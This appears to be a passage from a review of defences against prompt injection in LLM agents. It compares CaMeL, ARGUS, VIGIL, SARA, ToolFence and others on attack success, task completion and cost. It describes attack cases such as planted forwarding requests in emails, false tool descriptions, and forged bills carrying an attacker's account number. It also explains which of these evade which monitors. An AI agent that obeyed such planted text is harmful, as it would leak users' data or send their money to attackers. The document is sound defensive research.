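With no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.39%. The gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo amounts to only three of the 97 harmless tasks and may be due to chance. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in two to five of the 97 harmless tasks.

Much of AgentSentry's benefit comes from letting the agent continue with the cleaned email. On AgentDojo's office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the agent finished 92.3% of the attacked tasks with AgentSentry, but only 55.4% when it had to stop at each alarm. Both versions blocked every attack. MELON, an earlier defence that also uses reruns, cut the average attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.95%, but the agent completed only 30.3% of attacked tasks, compared with 50.4% with no defence.

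The reruns roughly double the time a task takes. With Qwen3-Max, a harmless task took 38.0 seconds instead of 17.1 and used 2.5 times as many tokens. A task under attack took 50.1 seconds instead of 26.4.

AgentSentry did worse on longer workflows, in which the planted text took effect many steps later or was spread over several sources. Of 96 attacks, 11 succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. In 48 of the attacks, the planted text left the authorised email's purpose and recipient unchanged but tried to make the agent collect extra private material to put in it. Seven of these succeeded, compared with 43 without the check for gradual changes.

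### Limiting what untrusted values can decide

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. One model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a small program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns values. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may see it.

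In the email example, the program fetches the newest message, has the second model extract the title, time and room, and creates the event. The planted request cannot add a forwarding step, because the first model finished the program before the agent opened the email. The interpreter can also refuse a call if its policy does not allow that argument to contain a value from that source.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way.

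| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 0.1% | 72.5% | 40.9% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 25.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 0.3% | 87.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.9% | 0.2% | 79.0% | 49.4% |

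CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by between 16 and 40 percentage points. The testers were promoting a rival defence, and both models they used are small and dated, so a stronger planning model might complete more of these tasks. Some loss comes with the design, however, because a request such as "do what Alice asked in her email" gives the planner almost nothing to plan from.

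On attacked tasks with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL used 2.1 times as many input tokens on AgentDojo and 1.7 times as many on AgentDyn. In the ToolFence study, CaMeL took 12.95 times as long to run as the undefended agent on a subset of tasks.

Whoever writes the tool descriptions can also influence the planner. Lin and colleagues tested CaMeL on SIREN, their set of false tool descriptions, status reports and errors. Attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time on Qwen3-max and 27.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although CaMeL stopped every ordinary injection in the same study.

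ARGUS, by Weng and colleagues, lets the agent decide as it goes and checks the evidence behind each decision. It keeps a graph that links every tool call to the text the agent had read beforehand, and every result to the call that fetched it. As each result arrives, a model labels the passages in it as benign or anomalous. An anomalous passage stays in the context, but the agent cannot rely on it for a call that changes something.

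Before such a call, ARGUS traces every argument back through the graph to the passages that support it. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model judges whether the benign ones alone would be enough to support the argument. A separate check compares the whole action with three limits that ARGUS drew from the user's request at the start. The calendar entry passes because its time and room trace back to Dana's proposal. Forwarding fails both checks because only the planted passage supports the address and the user didn't ask for anything like it. ARGUS then returns a hint about what to correct, and the agent can try again.

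Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on AgentLure, their own benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks that depend on outside information. Attack success fell from 28.8% to 3.8%. The agent completed 87.5% of the 40 harmless tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of two tasks if each ran once. Token use rose by 24%. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 38.1% to 5.0%. However, blocking an attack seldom enabled the agent to finish a task it would otherwise have failed. Under attack on AgentLure, it finished 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

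The researchers then gave attackers the full design, the prompts and the logs of earlier blocked attempts. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but the rate for attacks through messages from another agent rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. Such messages normally report what someone has already decided or delegated, so a false one looks ordinary.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, takes the final decision away from the model. A gate outside the model sorts the fields of every tool by what they control. If $W$ is text that an attacker could have written and $X$ is a protected field, such as a recipient, a file path or an approval, the rule is

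$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D_{\text{authorized}} \to X$$

$D$ is a typed release, a single value that trusted code has checked and approved for one field. In the email example, trusted code could turn "Thursday at two" into a time interval and release it for the event's start time. That release would not let the same text determine a recipient or a tool. Dana's wording can go into the event's description as plain data, provided nothing acts on it later.

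The gate makes two further checks to cover what the field rule would miss. For a payload such as a code change, it authorises the exact effect on the files, so the agent cannot reuse the approval on another version of the project. The call also needs a permission that the gate uses up when the call runs. A summary of all three approvals ties them to one action and becomes invalid if that action changes. *CONTINUITY* (2026) similarly lets an outside value set a protected field only with a signed credential for that value, field and task.

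Santos-Grueiro's main measure is the number of escapes, meaning calls that run without the necessary authority. This differs from an attack success rate because a bad policy could fully authorise a harmful call. There were no escapes in 400 coding tasks, as expected of a correctly built gate. The agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. In the other 169, it produced unreadable output (73), failed to get authorisation for the effect (61), or ran an authorised change that did not solve the problem (35). The agent would have failed some of these tasks without the gate, so the gate caused fewer than 169 failures.

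### Approving a plan or a call before it takes effect

Lin and colleagues designed VIGIL to let an agent explore possible actions before carrying one out. A model writes an outline of the task and a set of limits, using only the user's request. For the email example, the outline would be to read a message, create an event and report back, and the limits might exclude sending anything. Another model rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands and pressure. The agent then drafts several ways to carry out the next step. A verifier checks whether each draft respects the limits and is necessary for the request, and the runtime carries out only a draft that passes. If the verifier rejects a draft, the agent tries another.

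| Model | Tool attacks, no defence | Tool attacks, VIGIL | Ordinary injections, no defence | Ordinary injections, VIGIL | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 73.8% | 8.1% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 0.2% | 65.3% | 40.8% |

The tool attacks are from SIREN and the ordinary injections from AgentDojo. VIGIL's verifier provided most of the protection, and without it 45.1% of the tool attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer harmless tasks with VIGIL, and under tool attack the agents still completed only 27.5% and 18.5% of users' tasks.

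VIGIL saves the paths it has approved, so verification time leveled off over 100 consecutive tasks, even with 3,074 tools. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks with many possible paths could require a lot of computation. The rewriting step may also lose useful information. Its instructions tell the model to delete any sentence in a tool's description that reports an error or says a system is unavailable, and to delete when in doubt, so the model would delete genuine warnings too.

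SARA, the defence proposed in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, checks calls one at a time. It first turns the request into a list of permitted effects. A model then examines each tool result in isolation for text that urges an action. If it finds any, SARA records the action and its arguments, and from then on reviews every call with outside effects. Each call must fit the user's goal, follow from steps that have already succeeded, and have an acceptable source for each argument.

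An argument recorded as suspect stays suspect, so a planted address does not become acceptable if it later turns up in a contact list. Without this rule, attack success with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 0.65%. When the record of successful steps was removed, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 53.5% of attacked tasks instead of 63.4%, because it could no longer justify using identifiers it had legitimately looked up.

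In the four set-ups used to test CaMeL, SARA kept attack success between 0.06% and 0.63%, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 5.8 to 11.8 points. With GPT-4o-mini, SARA used about twice as many input tokens as the undefended agent.

ToolFence combines a model with fixed rules. Before the agent starts, an isolated model reads the user's request and the trusted tool schemas and writes a set of capabilities. Each capability specifies a tool, the permitted effect, the allowed source of each argument and how many times it may be used. A deterministic monitor then checks every tool call against these capabilities. In the email example, the set would include a capability to create one event with details from the newest message, but none to forward mail.

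The first set of capabilities may lack one that the task turns out to need, such as searching a drive for a file that the user wants to attach. Another isolated model then reviews the missing capability. If it approves, the monitor adds the capability and checks the call again. Later calls of the same kind need no new review.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max, ToolFence lowered attack success from 21.2% to 0% and reduced completion of harmless tasks by 2.0 points. Tasks in a measured subset took 1.63 times as long. We cannot tell from these figures whether ToolFence is better than AgentSentry or VIGIL. All three studies ran Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo, but attack success without a defence was 21.2%, 33.2% and 38.9%, so the attacks or the agents must have differed.

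### Paying a bill from the inbox

A user who writes "pay the bill in my inbox" authorises a payment but names neither the amount nor the payee. The model has to take both from an email, which anyone could have sent. A rule against taking a payee from untrusted text would make the task impossible.

Checking only the tool's name is not enough when someone has added a note to a genuine bill asking for the same sum again as a service charge. Weng and colleagues show that Tool Filter, which lists the allowed tools from the user's request, lets the second payment through because the task needs the payment tool. ARGUS blocks it because nothing the agent read earlier supports the charge. ToolFence handles a related case, in which another message names a different account. Its monitor rejects any account number that doesn't come from the bill, because the user's request ties the payee to the bill.

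The problem is much harder if the bill itself is forged. The forged bill contains no instruction, only an attacker's account number in place of the electricity company's. A defence that knows only the user's request and where each value came from cannot distinguish this bill from a genuine one that arrives by the same route in the same layout, so it must allow both payments or block both. Recording the account number helps only if the defence has something to compare it with.

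The table shows what each design does with the false account number. Only AgentSentry and ARGUS report tests of such a case. The other entries follow from how the systems work.

| Design | Treatment of a false payee with no instruction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry | Accepts it if nothing nearby reads as an instruction | 2 of 5 such attacks succeeded |
| CaMeL | Records that it came from an email; a policy must decide whether that is acceptable | Design |
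| ARGUS | Accepts it if the forged bill is the only evidence | One published failure |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | Accepts it only if trusted code approves the value for the payee field | Design |
| VIGIL | Accepts it if the payment fits the limits drawn from the request | Design |
| SARA | Does not start a full review, because the bill urges no action | Design |
| ToolFence | Accepts it if it came from the bill that the user named | Design |

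Of the attacks designed against each part of AgentSentry, 19 worked on the undefended agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry. Both stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The model found no passage to remove, so the cleaned text was identical to the original and the score was zero. In the three similar attacks that AgentSentry stopped, the false value had some procedural wording around it.

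VIGIL did worst against attacks that advertised a more convenient tool, which still succeeded 24.0% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool advertised as paying bills in one step seems to serve the user's request, even if it secretly adds a fee.

Catching a forged bill requires information from outside the bill. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the trusted code could compare the account on the bill with a list of approved payees, though the agent would then need help with every new supplier. Santos-Grueiro's paper does not claim that such checks are complete. Weng and colleagues propose signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons with other records. For example, comparing the bill with last month's might be enough to reveal a changed account number.

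Limiting the number of calls can reduce the harm from some other false facts. If the calendar falsely reports that Dana's meeting could not be saved, the agent may try to enter it again. ToolFence and Context-to-Execution Integrity can both permit the entry only once, which prevents the duplicate even if nobody detects the false error. The same limit would block a legitimate retry after a real failure, so the runtime needs an independent way to check whether the meeting is in the calendar.

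### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Researchers disagree about whether a program or a model should make the final decision on a tool call. Santos-Grueiro argues for a deterministic gate, reasoning that outside text may explain an action but should never be able to authorise one. An attacker cannot change the gate's decision by rewording an email, and anyone can inspect the rule behind it.

Before the gate can work, someone has to classify every field of every tool and write code to check the values and effects. The gate also reduces flexibility because it rejects anything unclassified, and it protects a tool only if calls to that tool cannot bypass it. Fixed rules can also allow too much, as Tool Filter did with the second payment, or be too strict. In the AgentSentry study, Tool Filter stopped every attack on Qwen3-Max, but the agent then completed only 6.2% of harmless tasks.

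Lin et al. and Weng et al. rely on models because an agent often learns what a task requires only after it has started. A model can recognise that a late payment fee follows from two figures in a bill, which would be tedious to write as a rule. But each judgement takes time and tokens, and its quality depends on the model, as VIGIL's losses on Gemini 2.5 Pro show. Hostile text can also mislead the model that checks it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* cites earlier attacks on model-based detectors and says that SARA, which depends on a model's judgement, offers no formal guarantee.

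Asking the user avoids both problems in principle. But Li and colleagues note in the ToolFence paper that people accept the vast majority of permission requests, so frequent requests lead them to approve without much thought.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what the model can read and what it can approve. The model that writes ToolFence's first capabilities sees no outside text, so it may misunderstand the user, but an outsider cannot steer it. The model that examines tool results for SARA reads hostile text, but it can only trigger a review, not approve a call. A model that reads the attacker's text and can also release a payment is more exposed than either.

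The balance also depends on the action. If a judge wrongly rejects a calendar entry, the user loses a minute, and if it wrongly approves one, the user can delete it. A wrongly approved payment may be impossible to recover. An agent could reasonably let a model choose searches and meeting titles but use a fixed rule to restrict which accounts can receive money.
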